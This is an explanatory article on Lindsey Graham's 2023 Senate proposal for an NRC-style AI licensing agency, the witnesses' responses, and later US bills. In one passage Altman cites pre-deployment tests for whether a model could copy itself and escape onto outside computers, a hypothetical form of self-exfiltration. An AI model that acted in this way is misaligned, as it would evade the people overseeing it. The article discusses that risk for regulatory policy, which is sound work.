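# Lindsey Graham's call for an AI licensing agency at the May 2023 Senate hearing

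## What Graham proposed and what the witnesses answered

On 16 May 2023 Lindsey Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, proposed at a Senate hearing that the United States create an agency to grant and withdraw licences for artificial intelligence tools. His model was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal body that licenses civilian nuclear plants. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed with him, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, also backed an agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM did not think the country needed one.

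The Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the hearing. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Graham was the senior Republican on the full committee but not a member of the subcommittee. The official hearing print, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), lists him as "also present", along with Dick Durbin, Cory Booker and Peter Welch. Blumenthal offered him an opening statement, but he declined, saying he wanted to hear the witnesses.

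OpenAI had released ChatGPT only in November 2022 and its stronger model GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Altman's written statement, reprinted in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023). Blumenthal opened the session by playing a clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Altman and other technology executives had been at the White House earlier that month, but Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping AI rules.

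The senators kept returning to social media. "We failed to seize that moment," Blumenthal said. Much of the regret concerned Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said that the government had in effect excused a young industry from liability to give it breathing space, and that he was not sure he liked the outcome. "Me, either," Altman replied. Graham's questions grew out of the same regret and only later turned to nuclear plants.

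### Graham's questions

Graham was the sixth senator to question the witnesses, and he began with lawsuits. He described a mother who tells a company three times that people are using its app to bully her child. The company's terms of use promise to prevent bullying, but it never answers, the child kills herself, and the family cannot sue. Graham asked whether the witnesses agreed that nobody wanted to do that again. Altman said yes. Marcus pointed out that reproducing content is fundamentally different from generating it, which matters because Section 230 was written for companies that carry other people's words. He then agreed that people who suffer harm should be able to hold someone liable. Montgomery said that IBM had long wanted liability to depend on whether a company had taken reasonable care.

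Altman told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming Section 230 protection. He said he lacked the legal expertise to say whether a person harmed by ChatGPT could sue under existing law, but he thought companies should bear clear responsibility.

Graham then named three "time-tested ways to protect consumers against any product": statutes, the courts and agencies. He said that there were no statutes for AI, but that the courts might be open, though they were not for social media. As an example of an agency's role, he said that nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear power plant, because a commission licenses the plant and governs how it is built. He asked whether the tools Altman was creating should need a licence too.

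"Yes. We've been calling for this," Altman said. He began another sentence, "We think any", but Graham moved on before he could finish. The unfinished sentence matters a little because Graham had asked about "these tools" without any limit, whereas Altman elsewhere in the hearing confined licensing to models above some level of capability. Altman later told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted the scheme for the much more powerful systems he expected, not for what models could do at the time. The two men agreed about licensing, but they may have had different products in mind.

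Graham then asked whether the simplest and most effective way to do this was an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress, which should be easy to create". Altman said OpenAI would be enthusiastic. Marcus said, "Absolutely", but he was answering only about the agency, since Graham never asked him about licences. When Hirono asked what a licensing scheme might look like, Marcus leaned towards the Food and Drug Administration as a model, with developers having to make a safety case "in order to get that license". A safety case is a developer's documented argument, open to outside review, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

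Montgomery was the only witness who resisted the proposal. She said she "would have some nuances" and would build on what was already in place. When Graham asked whether there should be an agency to regulate the technology, she answered, "I don't think so." When asked whether a company should need a licence to produce one of these tools, she said, "Some of them, potentially, yes." Graham said he could not understand how anyone could do without an agency for "the most transformative technology maybe ever".

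Graham returned to Altman and asked why he was so willing. Altman said that OpenAI had been open about the technology's downsides as well as its benefits. Graham used ladders as a comparison, saying that a person can sue the maker of a faulty one but that there are also standards for making them. He then offered what he called his "two cents' worth", proposing that Congress empower "an agency that issues them a license and can take it away". He asked whether a company would have some incentive to behave if it could lose its business. Altman replied, "Clearly, that should be part of what an agency can do."

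Graham said little else about the agency's design. He did not say which tools would need a licence or what a company would have to show to get one. He spent the rest of his time on China, which he thought any world organisation would have to deal with, and on whether a drone could choose its own target.

The wording of this exchange differs between versions. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, published a rush version on the day of the hearing and told readers to check quotations against the video. It omits several one-word answers, including Marcus's "Absolutely" on the agency, so Graham appears to ask him and get no reply. It puts Altman's "Yes" to the same question at the end of Graham's own line. It also gives the central phrase as an agency "that issues and a license", where the Senate Judiciary Committee print has "issues them a license". These differences don't change the meaning of the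 proposal, but someone using only the rush version could easily miscount who agreed.

### Montgomery's objection

In her opening statement, Montgomery had asked Congress for what IBM calls precision regulation: rules on particular uses of AI rather than on the technology itself. The strictest rules would apply to the uses most dangerous to people, which the law would have to define. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system. For high-risk uses, they would also have to assess the system's likely effects, including bias, and attest that they had done so. She told Senator Chris Coons that any algorithm used in elections, for instance, should come with disclosure about its data and performance.

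Graham's licence, by contrast, would apply to the tool before anyone has put it to a particular use. Lending and hiring already have regulators and laws, and Montgomery said later in the hearing that a company that discriminates with the help of an AI tool is already responsible for doing so. On this view, uses are what need regulating, and a general AI agency would regulate the wrong thing. Her answer "some of them, potentially" is compatible with this, since a licence could be one of the stricter rules for a dangerous use. She was trying to return to the need to define risks when Graham changed the subject.

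Montgomery also gave Coons a more practical reason. Waiting for a new agency might slow action on present risks, and existing regulators had said they could act within their own fields. Coons replied that those regulators were short of resources and lacked many of the statutory powers they needed, and Montgomery agreed. This was a real concession, though it could also support strengthening the existing regulators. Readers could miss it in the transcript Hendrix published, which runs her "Absolutely" and "Correct" into Coons's speech.

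Hirono raised a harder problem. She said the same AI tool can produce a joke or something like an election fraud, and she did not see how a rule about uses could separate the two. Her time ran out before Montgomery could answer. Montgomery could have repeated what she had told Durbin earlier, that regulation should apply where the "technology meets society". That principle works well enough for a bank that buys a system to score loans. It is less obvious what it would require of a company releasing a general-purpose chatbot to millions of people, which was the case most of the senators had in mind.

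Her position then seemed to soften. Booker reminded her that several federal agencies deal with cars and asked whether she could imagine the need for something specific and nimble for AI. "Oh, absolutely. Yes," she said. He then asked whether she would encourage Congress to work out the right tailored agency. She answered, "So, yes," after saying she would encourage Congress to understand the technology and emerging risks, and to have the skills and resources to regulate "the uses of the technology".

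Montgomery's two yeses probably do not amount to a change of mind. In the first, she agreed that one can picture the need for an agency. Her second yes ended a sentence describing precision regulation with a better-equipped government. But an account that quotes only "I don't think so" omits part of her sworn testimony. Welch, who spoke directly after Booker, still counted two of the three witnesses as favouring an agency, and Montgomery did not correct him. She told him that "agency or no agency" companies should answer for the harm their AI was already doing.

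### Who raised the idea first

Altman raised licensing before Graham did. In his opening statement, he suggested that the government consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a capability threshold, but he did not mention a new agency. Marcus was the first witness to ask for one. When Durbin asked which existing agency could meet the challenge, Marcus said the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission could do part of it. But he said the risks were so numerous, and the technical knowledge so hard to keep up with, that the country probably needed "a Cabinet-level organization". Altman said he wanted to echo Marcus's support, then made the case for something global.

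Partway through the questioning, Graham combined the two ideas, an agency and licensing, and added the power to revoke a licence. Altman took up the combination soon afterwards, when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Altman's first was a new body that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the licence. Marcus called for a safety review before wide release and a monitoring agency with authority to recall products.

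In September 2022, Graham was already proposing revocable licences for social media companies. The Washington Times (2022) reported that he was working on a regulator with Hawley and with Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and that companies might lose their licences for censoring too much or for failing to stop criminal activity or foreign interference. At the time, he compared the licences to those of estate agents and drivers. "It's a license, right?" he told Communications Daily (2022), which also reported that Durbin and Blumenthal were interested in the concept. By February 2023, The Washington Times (2023) reported, he and Warren were considering a "digital regulatory commission" that could shut down sites that failed to protect children from sexual exploitation. It looks very much as though Graham came to the AI hearing with a design he had made for social media and found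 a witness from the AI industry who wanted something similar.

Welch had introduced his own bill for a digital commission in the House the year before and planned to reintroduce it. He told the witnesses that "we absolutely have to have an agency" covering both social media and AI. Durbin hoped Congress would create a US agency, and Booker was sympathetic. The subcommittee's two leaders, Blumenthal and Hawley, were less enthusiastic. Blumenthal said that even ten new agencies would have no effect without money and scientific expertise, though he granted at the end that Congress's slowness might be a reason to create one. Hawley, whom Graham had named as a partner in the 2022 plan, said an agency might work but worried about regulatory capture and suggested letting people sue the companies instead.

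Later accounts have tended to credit the whole idea to Altman. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* treated licensing as his proposal and the centrepiece of his testimony. Fortune (2025) wrote that he had proposed a new federal agency to license and audit models. Both accurately describe what Altman told Kennedy, but they omit that Marcus had asked for an agency before him and that Graham had wanted one with the same power over social media. Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products*, a hostile piece from a free-market advocacy group, called licensing Altman's "regulatory moat" but did mention Graham's earlier plan.

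The other common mistake is to describe the witnesses as unanimous. In a memorandum written on the day of the hearing, the law firm Akin Gump (2023) reported that "witnesses advocated for a regulatory regime" of licensing and transparency requirements, which is true of two of them but misleading about Montgomery. *Oversight of AI*, a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn, more accurately reports that senators and witnesses broadly agreed that AI needed regulation but differed over how, and how much.

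### Bombs, reactors and laboratories

Graham compared AI with nuclear power plants, rather than nuclear weapons, because the plants are useful but dangerous and people may build them with a regulator's permission. Hawley had asked in his opening remarks whether AI would turn out like the printing press, which spread knowledge and liberty, or like the atom bomb. Graham picked up the comparison, saying that the bomb had "put a cloud over humanity" but that nuclear power might help with climate change.

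Altman and Marcus, not Graham, made two further comparisons, both to international bodies. Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear activities in different countries, as a precedent for global rules. Marcus had suggested that the world might eventually need something like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, devoted to AI safety. His proposal was for shared research and did not include licences. Senators sometimes conflated the two bodies. Durbin described CERN as "the international arbiter of nuclear research, I suppose", and Coons spoke of "CERN and nuclear energy" as a single model.

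Near the end of the hearing, Welch said that nobody builds a nuclear reactor without a licence, and that AI systems should likewise require a licence and independent testing. Altman replied, "I think it's a great analogy," which was his plainest endorsement of the reactor comparison.

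## How an AI licence would work and how far the nuclear comparison holds

Much of what people call licensing is weaker than what Graham proposed. A licence is official permission that an activity legally requires and that the authority can refuse, suspend or revoke. Registration only requires a developer to tell the authority who it is and what it is building, and the developer can then go ahead without waiting for an answer. An agency that must accept every properly completed form is therefore keeping a register, even if it calls the document it issues a licence.

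Mandatory testing amounts to licensing only if a bad result keeps the model off the market. Blumenthal asked whether independent laboratories should give AI models scorecards similar to nutrition labels, and Altman and Marcus both supported the idea, according to the transcript Hendrix published. With scorecards alone, though, a company could still release a model that scored badly. Rules on uses, which IBM preferred, govern what people do with a model rather than the model itself. Altman suggested one such rule to Hirono, that generated images should always come with a clear statement that AI made them. She replied that this did not need an entire licensing scheme, and he agreed.

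Hawley preferred liability, which applies after someone has been harmed. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. In the Senate Judiciary Committee print, he proposed a federal right to sue, individually or in class actions, for people who say AI harmed them, for instance with false medical or election information. Altman asked whether people could not already sue. Marcus said the plan would make a lot of lawyers wealthy but would be too slow, since litigation can take a decade or more. Hawley asked whether he really thought it would be slower than Congress, and Marcus said that in some ways it would.

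Hawley's better reply was that the threat of a lawsuit is powerful in itself, and he asked how IBM would like to be sued for $100 billion. That is a fair point, and Marcus said he did not want to rule out litigation, but he thought the law had gaps. For example, a foreign actor might produce billions of pieces of misinformation, and existing law deals with them one at a time, if at all. Liability also works only if the victims can still sue and the company can pay, which is a poor assumption for the catastrophic harms most often given as a reason for licensing.

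### Altman's scheme and Marcus's safety case

Altman outlined a licensing scheme to Kennedy, then discussed its scope with Ossoff and its timing with Hirono, and his three answers are not entirely consistent. He told Kennedy that the agency's safety standards should centre on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. A model would have to pass these tests before its developer could deploy it, and experts independent of both the company and the agency would audit the results. When Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to administer such rules, Altman said he loved his current job but offered to send the names of people who would be.

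Ossoff asked which systems the law would cover. Altman said the easiest answer was a compute threshold, based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The threshold would have to change, falling as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a capability threshold, based on what a model can do, which he thought would be harder to define but more accurate. He said start-ups, individual researchers and open-source developers working below the threshold could proceed under "a different framework", though they might still need some rules.

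Whether a licensing threshold is based on computation or capability affects when a licence can apply. A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before it starts training, so an agency could require a licence at that point. The agency can't measure a model's capabilities until there is a model to test, so a capability threshold suits decisions about release much better than decisions about training. Altman seems to have wanted control at both stages. He spoke to Kennedy of tests before deployment, but told Hawley that what mattered was standards "that a model needs to pass before training".

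Altman gave two examples of capabilities that would require a licence. The ability to help create novel biological agents is a plausible threshold, but the ability to persuade, manipulate or influence a person's behaviour or beliefs is far too broad as he worded it. Earlier in the hearing, Marcus had cited research in which opinionated language models changed their users' views, which suggests that models already on the market might have needed a licence. Yet Altman had told Hirono that he meant the scheme for AI approaching artificial general intelligence, with abilities as broad as a person's. The second example probably does not deserve much weight, because he was answering Ossoff off the cuff and had asked to send a considered list instead.

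In July 2023, Markus Anderljung and colleagues set out a more careful version in *Frontier AI Regulation*. It proposed safety standards for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, along with registration and reporting so that governments could anticipate new developments. Licensing was one possible way to enforce the standards. Later work has further questioned the compute threshold. Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a limit on training computation misses the improvements developers can get by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), suggested regulating the largest developers, identified for example by their research spending, instead of individual models. That would avoid some of the measurement problem,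 but a company's budget is an even less direct guide to danger than its computation.

Marcus wanted developers to make a safety case, on the model of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. A developer would have to show why a product's benefits outweighed its harms, and outside scientists would decide whether it had dealt with enough of the risks, though Marcus said twice that he was no expert on agencies. He was less worried about training than about releasing a product to 100 million people without external review. He said a company might first deploy to one million or ten million people and find the problems sooner, which is closer to a clinical trial than to anything in reactor licensing.

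### The NRC's procedure, step by step

Under the traditional process, a reactor needs a construction permit and then an operating licence. The applicant first submits a safety analysis report. According to the NRC, this contains the reactor's design and comprehensive data on the site, and describes hypothetical accidents and the features that would prevent them or lessen their effects. NRC staff check the design against the regulations, considering operation and eventual decommissioning as well as construction.

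A separate group of technical experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviews the application and the staff's evaluation in a public meeting and reports to the five commissioners. There is also a public hearing, which takes place before a three-member board, according to an older NRC account. To get its permit, the applicant must provide what the NRC calls "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety. During construction, the applicant finalises the design and applies for the operating licence, submitting a final safety analysis report on what it has installed.

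The two steps correspond fairly closely to permission to train a model and permission to release it. The documents are harder to match. Engineers can work out a great deal about a reactor from its design, but dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly in AI models, which Anderljung and colleagues identified as a central difficulty. Before training, a developer could describe its data, its security and the tests it planned to run, but could not say with confidence what the model would be able to do. The first permit would therefore be a judgement about the company's precautions, and regulators would have to rely mostly on the second.

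Another difficulty is that licensing takes time. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse's *Opening Remarks of Ranking Member Whitehouse* (2026) says the NRC's fastest-ever licence renewal took just under 12 months. Altman told Coons that OpenAI had spent well over six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. A renewal differs from a first review, but an AI agency that worked at that pace could easily approve a model after its developer had a better one.

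A reactor's operator, design and activity are all at one site, so it is fairly clear what the NRC is licensing. An AI agency would have to choose whether to license companies, training runs, models or releases. If it licensed companies, it could inspect their security and management, but it would learn little about whether the latest model was dangerous. Licensing each training run would let it stop a dangerous model from being created, but it would have to decide when least is known about the model. Licensing models is difficult because developers keep changing them. If only releases needed a licence, a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally without approval. Altman's phrase to Kennedy, "any effort", could cover all of these. A company licence combined with approval of major releases looks the most workable, perhaps with advance notice of large training runs, though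 requiring notice alone would be registration rather than licensing.

The NRC oversees a plant for its whole lifetime after licensing it, and its grounds for revoking a licence transfer to AI fairly well. The NRC's *Revocation, suspension, modification of licenses, permits, and approvals for cause* allows revocation for a material false statement in the application, or for the discovery of conditions that would have justified refusing the licence. FindLaw's copy of the same rule also includes breaches of the licence, the regulations or the Commission's orders. For an AI company, the equivalents might be misreporting a test result, finding a dangerous capability months after release, or switching off a safeguard that the licence required. The NRC also has the useful power to suspend or modify a licence, in whole or in part, whereas Graham talked of taking companies out of business.

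### Where the comparison helps and where it strains

The reactor comparison is most helpful for deciding whom to watch. Altman told Booker that only a small number of companies would have the resources to train true frontier models, and that having fewer to watch had benefits as well as dangers. He also pointed to the chip supply chain and the limited number of competitive processors as sources of US leverage. Large data centres are hard to hide, and an agency could feasibly supervise ten companies but not every programmer. Ord's argument weakens this case a little, since the computation used to answer questions does not all have to happen in one place.

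The nuclear comparison also supports the case for acting in advance. It would be unacceptable to let a company build a reactor without review and rely on lawsuits after a meltdown. The same reasoning applies to an AI model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but the comparison doesn't show how likely it is that a given model could do so.

Licensing AI is difficult because there is no agreed measure of its risk. Nuclear regulators can set limits on radiation exposure and assess whether a plant will stay within them. Altman proposed audits of "percentages of performance on question X or Y", but a test score does not measure the probability of harm. A model might fail a test because the examiners prompted it badly, or pass a safety test and then behave differently once connected to other software. The agency would still have to decide what score was safe enough, and the NRC's experience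 would be of little help with that decision.

The range of uses is a problem for Marcus's FDA-style review as well. A power reactor is built to make electricity, and the FDA can weigh a medicine's benefits against its harms for a particular illness. A general-purpose chatbot has no particular use to assess, so a safety case for "general use" would have to be either enormous or vague. Montgomery's argument for regulating uses is strongest here, though such rules would do little about a model that is dangerous in almost anyone's hands.

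AI licensing also raises a free speech question that reactor licensing does not. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* noted that it was unclear how licensing would fit with the First Amendment, which protects computer code as speech. The objection is probably more serious for a developer who wants to publish a model than for a company that runs one as a commercial service, but lawmakers would have to expect a court challenge to a licensing law.

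### Agents, open weights and a billion users

Suppose a three-person company builds an agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, on a large developer's licensed model. The licensed model resembles a certified standard design in reactor law, which the NRC describes as a pre-approved, "off-the-shelf" design. But the buyer of a certified design still needs a licence to build a plant. If AI law copied that rule, the three-person company would need its own licence, which Altman said he wanted to avoid. If the large developer's licence covered everything that others built on its model, it would miss the kind of product that worried Marcus most. His example was Auto-GPT, open-source software that gave AI systems access to the internet and to source code. Outsiders built it within weeks of OpenAI's release of plugins for ChatGPT.

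It would probably be better to put most of the duty on the large developer. Altman said that offering models through an API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to OpenAI's, let OpenAI keep safeguards in place. A licence could require the developer to watch for dangerous use and cut off customers. The small company would need separate approval only if its agent gained some serious new power, such as the ability to order equipment over the internet, an example Marcus gave. The agency would then have to judge the agent as well as the model, since the same model is riskier when it can act.

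None of that works once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model. An open-weight model might fall below the threshold on release, and a year later strangers could train it further until it can help with biological weapons. They might use very little computation, so a compute threshold that counted only their own work would not catch them. A capability threshold would catch them only if the agency knew who they were and could reach them. Revoking the original developer's licence would stop it from distributing more copies but would not affect existing ones.

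Reactor law relies on the dangerous material staying where the government can find it. PocketLaw's *Revocation, Suspension, Modification, Amendment of Licenses and Construction Permits, Emergency Operations* lists a section on "Retaking possession of special nuclear material", the fuel that can sustain a chain reaction. The government could not retake a file that thousands of people have copied. For open weights, the agency would therefore have to decide before release, based on what others could plausibly turn the model into. This test would be stricter than the one for a hosted service, and Altman's promise not to slow down open source would be hard to keep for the most capable open models. He admitted to Welch that even a smaller model could cause great harm.

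Revocation is technically much easier when a company runs the model on its own computers, because it can switch the service off. Marcus said that two earlier AI systems, Tay and Meta's Galactica, had been pulled after problems. He said he would also have temporarily withdrawn Microsoft's chatbot Sydney after it recommended that a journalist get a divorce, but Microsoft did not. Closing a service with a billion users would be harder because so much would depend on it. Hospitals, schools and thousands of small companies might lose it at once. A company would know that the bigger its service, the less believable the threat to close it.

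The nuclear regulations contain a partial answer in a section headed "Commission order for operation after revocation", which allows the government to take over a plant that has lost its licence and keep it running where the public needs it. An AI agency would struggle to do the same without the company's engineers. It could more easily order the company to return to an earlier version of the model, turn off a dangerous function or stop taking new customers. It could also refuse permission to train the next model, which would hurt the company significantly without cutting off anyone who relied on the current one.

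### The NRC since 2025

Graham offered the NRC as an example of an agency that works, but its recent history complicates that. In 1974, Congress gave the NRC sole authority to license commercial reactors, while the Department of Energy became the government's promoter of nuclear power. In 2025, President Donald Trump issued executive orders that reduced the NRC's independence. AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence*, a critical account from a research group, lists the changes as White House oversight of the NRC's rule-making, shorter licensing deadlines, and consultation with the Departments of Defense and Energy on radiation limits.

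The White House also removed a Democratic commissioner, Christopher Hanson, before the end of his term. At a Senate hearing that September, the NRC's chair, David Wright, confirmed that an Energy Department lawyer had said the NRC would "sort of rubber-stamp" reactors approved by the Departments of Energy or Defense (Camacho, Portuondo and Behr, 2025, *Takeaways from the big Senate NRC hearing*). Wright said he had refused. Two other commissioners, both Democrats, were not confident they could make the right safety decision without risking dismissal. The agency had lost 143 employees between January and June.

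The NRC still functions. Whitehouse, a Democrat and critic of the administration, praised it in 2026 for issuing its first commercial construction permit in nearly a decade to the reactor company TerraPower, months ahead of schedule. But he also said that staff losses remained alarmingly high, that the White House could quietly influence the NRC's rules, and that the commissioners' votes on those rules were no longer public.

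Independence may matter even more for an AI regulator than for a nuclear one. A president who can dismiss the commissioners can pressure them to approve an unsafe reactor. With AI, the president could also pressure them to threaten the licence of a company whose chatbot gave unwelcome answers. This is plausible because Graham's own earlier plan for social media would have let a regulator revoke a company's licence for censoring too much.

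## What became of the proposal after the hearing

On 27 July 2023, Graham and Elizabeth Warren introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, which would have created a federal commission that could license large technology companies and revoke their licences. This was probably the closest Graham came to turning his proposal into law, but the bill was about online platforms and applied to AI only indirectly.

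### The Graham-Warren bill

*Warren, Graham Unveil Bipartisan Bill to Rein in Big Tech* (2023), the announcement from Elizabeth Warren's Senate office, does not mention AI. It gives Facebook, Google and Amazon as examples of the companies concerned. Graham's statement is about bullied children, human trafficking and the exploitation of minors, much like his first questions at the hearing. He said a commission would give consumers "the power to punish" the companies "when appropriate".

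The commission would have been independent and bipartisan, and would have shared enforcement with the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice. Licensing would have been only a small part of its work. It would also have reviewed mergers, limited targeted advertising and made platforms hear appeals from users whose complaints they had rejected.

An Office of Licensing for Dominant Platforms would have issued the licences. Lenhart (2023) explained in *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency For AI and Other Digital Things* that only dominant platforms would need one, and that dominance would depend on monthly active users and net annual sales. The definition of a platform included services that allow "searches or queries that access or display a large volume of information", which Lenhart thought would probably cover generative AI tools. Whether an AI developer needed a licence would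 therefore have depended on the size of its service rather than the danger of its model, so a small company with a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not have needed one.

The timing also differed from what Graham had described in May. A nuclear reactor needs a licence before it is built, but under the bill a company could have launched a chatbot without a licence and applied for one only after the service had become dominant. The office would have licensed the company's continued operation, and the bill's licensing rules did not include a safety review of each new model.

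A platform would have kept its licence only if its chief executive, chief financial officer and chief information officer jointly certified every year that it complied with the rest of the law. Lenhart suggested that the law's content moderation rules might require a chatbot to tell users when it had blocked a prompt. The ban on favouring one's own products might have stopped Google from making applications run faster on Android if they used its language model. Google, Amazon and Microsoft might also have had to spin off their cloud businesses. These competition and consumer rules have little to do with the dangerous capabilities Altman wanted an agency to test for.

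The part of the bill closest to AI safety would have applied to companies of any size, including small AI companies that would not have needed a licence. They would have had a duty not to design services in ways likely to cause physical, economic or psychological injury, among other harms. Lenhart found it unclear whether this duty would cover non-profit developers, which are common in open source.

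The office could have revoked a licence only if it found "repeated, egregious, and illegal misconduct" that had caused harm and that the company had not taken measures to address. The NRC, by contrast, can revoke a licence over one material false statement in an application. A platform that repeatedly broke the law but made a plausible effort to reform each time might well have kept its licence, so the threat Graham had described to Altman would have been fairly weak in practice.

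The bill never left committee. LegiScan's *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023) lists only one action, the bill's referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. Graham and Durbin led that committee and both wanted an agency, but the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### Graham's later statements

Graham was still asking for an agency in January 2024. That month, he and Warren wrote to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who had been holding forums on AI. They were joining Michael Bennet and Peter Welch, who had their own bill for a digital commission. Bennet, Welch and colleagues (2024) asked for a "dedicated and nimble agency" covering AI and the technology industry as a whole, and warned that it would be a mistake to "fixate on AI". They cited the Food and Drug Administration, the Federal Communications Commission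 and the Federal Aviation Administration as precedents, but did not mention licences or repeat the nuclear comparison.

By December 2025, Graham was talking about standards rather than an agency. "You're going to have to have national standards, or else you'll drive everybody crazy," he told Paul Gigot of the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in Raw Story's *'You'll drive everybody crazy!' Trump ally undercuts him on key regulation issue*. He wanted guardrails but said "too much government" would leave the country behind. His one concrete example was about liability. He said the owner of a driverless car that runs somebody over is "on the hook".

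Raw Story misleadingly presented these remarks as a break with President Trump, who it said had sought to prevent national standards. Trump had signed an executive order against state AI laws that month. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) later reported a White House spokesperson's statement that the order directed the administration to work with Congress on national legislation. Graham may have wanted stricter national rules than Trump did, but wanting national rules did not in itself put him at odds with Trump.

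In the same month, Graham introduced the Sunset Section 230 Act with nine other senators, including Durbin, Hawley, Blumenthal and Welch, who had all questioned the witnesses in 2023. Lindsey Graham's Senate office (2025) quoted him as saying it was time to let people harmed by the platforms "have their day in court". The bill addressed the first complaint he had put to Altman. It would probably have mattered much less to OpenAI than to social media companies, since Altman had told him that OpenAI was not claiming Section 230 protection.

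In March 2026, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had co-sponsored Graham's repeal, included it in a broader draft AI bill that she said the president had asked her to attempt. According to Roll Call, her draft would also require chatbot developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users. Courts can enforce such a duty after an injury, but it does not require developers to get permission before releasing a product.

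Graham had died by August 2026, when his sister, Senator Darline Graham, won the Republican runoff for his seat (AP, *Sen. Darline Graham wins GOP primary runoff to replace her late brother*, 2026). He does not seem to have renounced licensing, but it was absent from the 2024 letter and from his reported remarks on AI in December 2025, and his last major technology bill relied on lawsuits.

### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

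Blumenthal and Hawley had been less enthusiastic about an agency at the hearing, but the short framework for an AI law they published in September 2023 was much closer to what Graham had described. An independent oversight body would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The high-risk uses were close to what Montgomery had wanted the law to concentrate on.

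To hold a licence, a developer would have to maintain programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants. The framework did not set out a procedure for revoking licences, but a developer that abandoned these programmes would presumably lose its licence.

The senators gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that would need a licence. OpenAI was already selling GPT-4, so the senators' requirement would have applied earlier than the one Altman wanted.

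Hawley's support is surprising, because in May he had worried about regulatory capture and preferred lawsuits to an agency. But the framework reflected both views, since it would hold the oversight body's staff to strict conflict-of-interest rules and let people harmed by AI sue.

In April 2024, Mitt Romney and three other senators outlined another licence, limited to frontier models and to extreme risks such as biological weapons. Developers would need the licence before releasing a model. It would also determine how widely they could share the model, which was a sensible answer to the problem of open weights. They might be allowed to publish a low-risk model openly but offer a riskier one only to vetted customers.

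When Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, they left out the licence. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and ban developers from deploying an advanced model without taking part, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Developers would not have to pass the tests. The department would also have to propose permanent rules to Congress, and those rules could be stricter.

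### Altman's answer in 2025

On 8 May 2025, Altman testified at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on competition with China. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, asked how much it would harm America's chances of winning the AI race to follow the European Union in adopting a heavy-handed system of prior government approval. Altman said it would be "disastrous".

Cruz's question was loaded, because a person can consistently want a narrow licence for a few models and oppose a heavy-handed one for everybody. It also exaggerated how strict European law is. The law requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to notify the European Commission and manage risks, but it does not require government approval for each release.

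Still, Altman had reversed his position, because the licence he proposed in 2023 was prior approval by any ordinary meaning. In 2025 he had a chance to say that he opposed the European approach but still wanted a licence for the most capable models, and he did not say so. He asked instead for a single "light touch" federal framework, and said it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of state rules.

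OpenAI had already taken a similar position in writing. In May 2023, shortly after the first hearing, Altman and two colleagues published a note on the governance of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They wanted an international authority that could inspect the most powerful systems, but no licences or audits for models below a high threshold. In March 2025, in a submission on the White House's planned AI strategy, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership between developers and the federal government, along with relief from state AI laws. OpenAI still supported government testing, but under this plan a developer could decline to take part and release its model anyway.

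### Bills and laws in 2026

In 2026, the White House considered vetting AI models before release but abandoned the plan, and its June order relied on voluntary testing instead. Members of Congress proposed stricter rules, though most of these would not require licences.

Two House bills from July show the main alternatives. A bipartisan bill sponsored by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The government could stop a model that was already causing trouble, much as it could by revoking a licence, but developers would not need its approval to release one.

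The other was the FRONTIER Act, from the Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its sponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require model cards (public descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. The requirements vary with the size of the developer. Much of this resembles the conditions of the Blumenthal-Hawley licence, but the bill would not require developers to obtain a licence.

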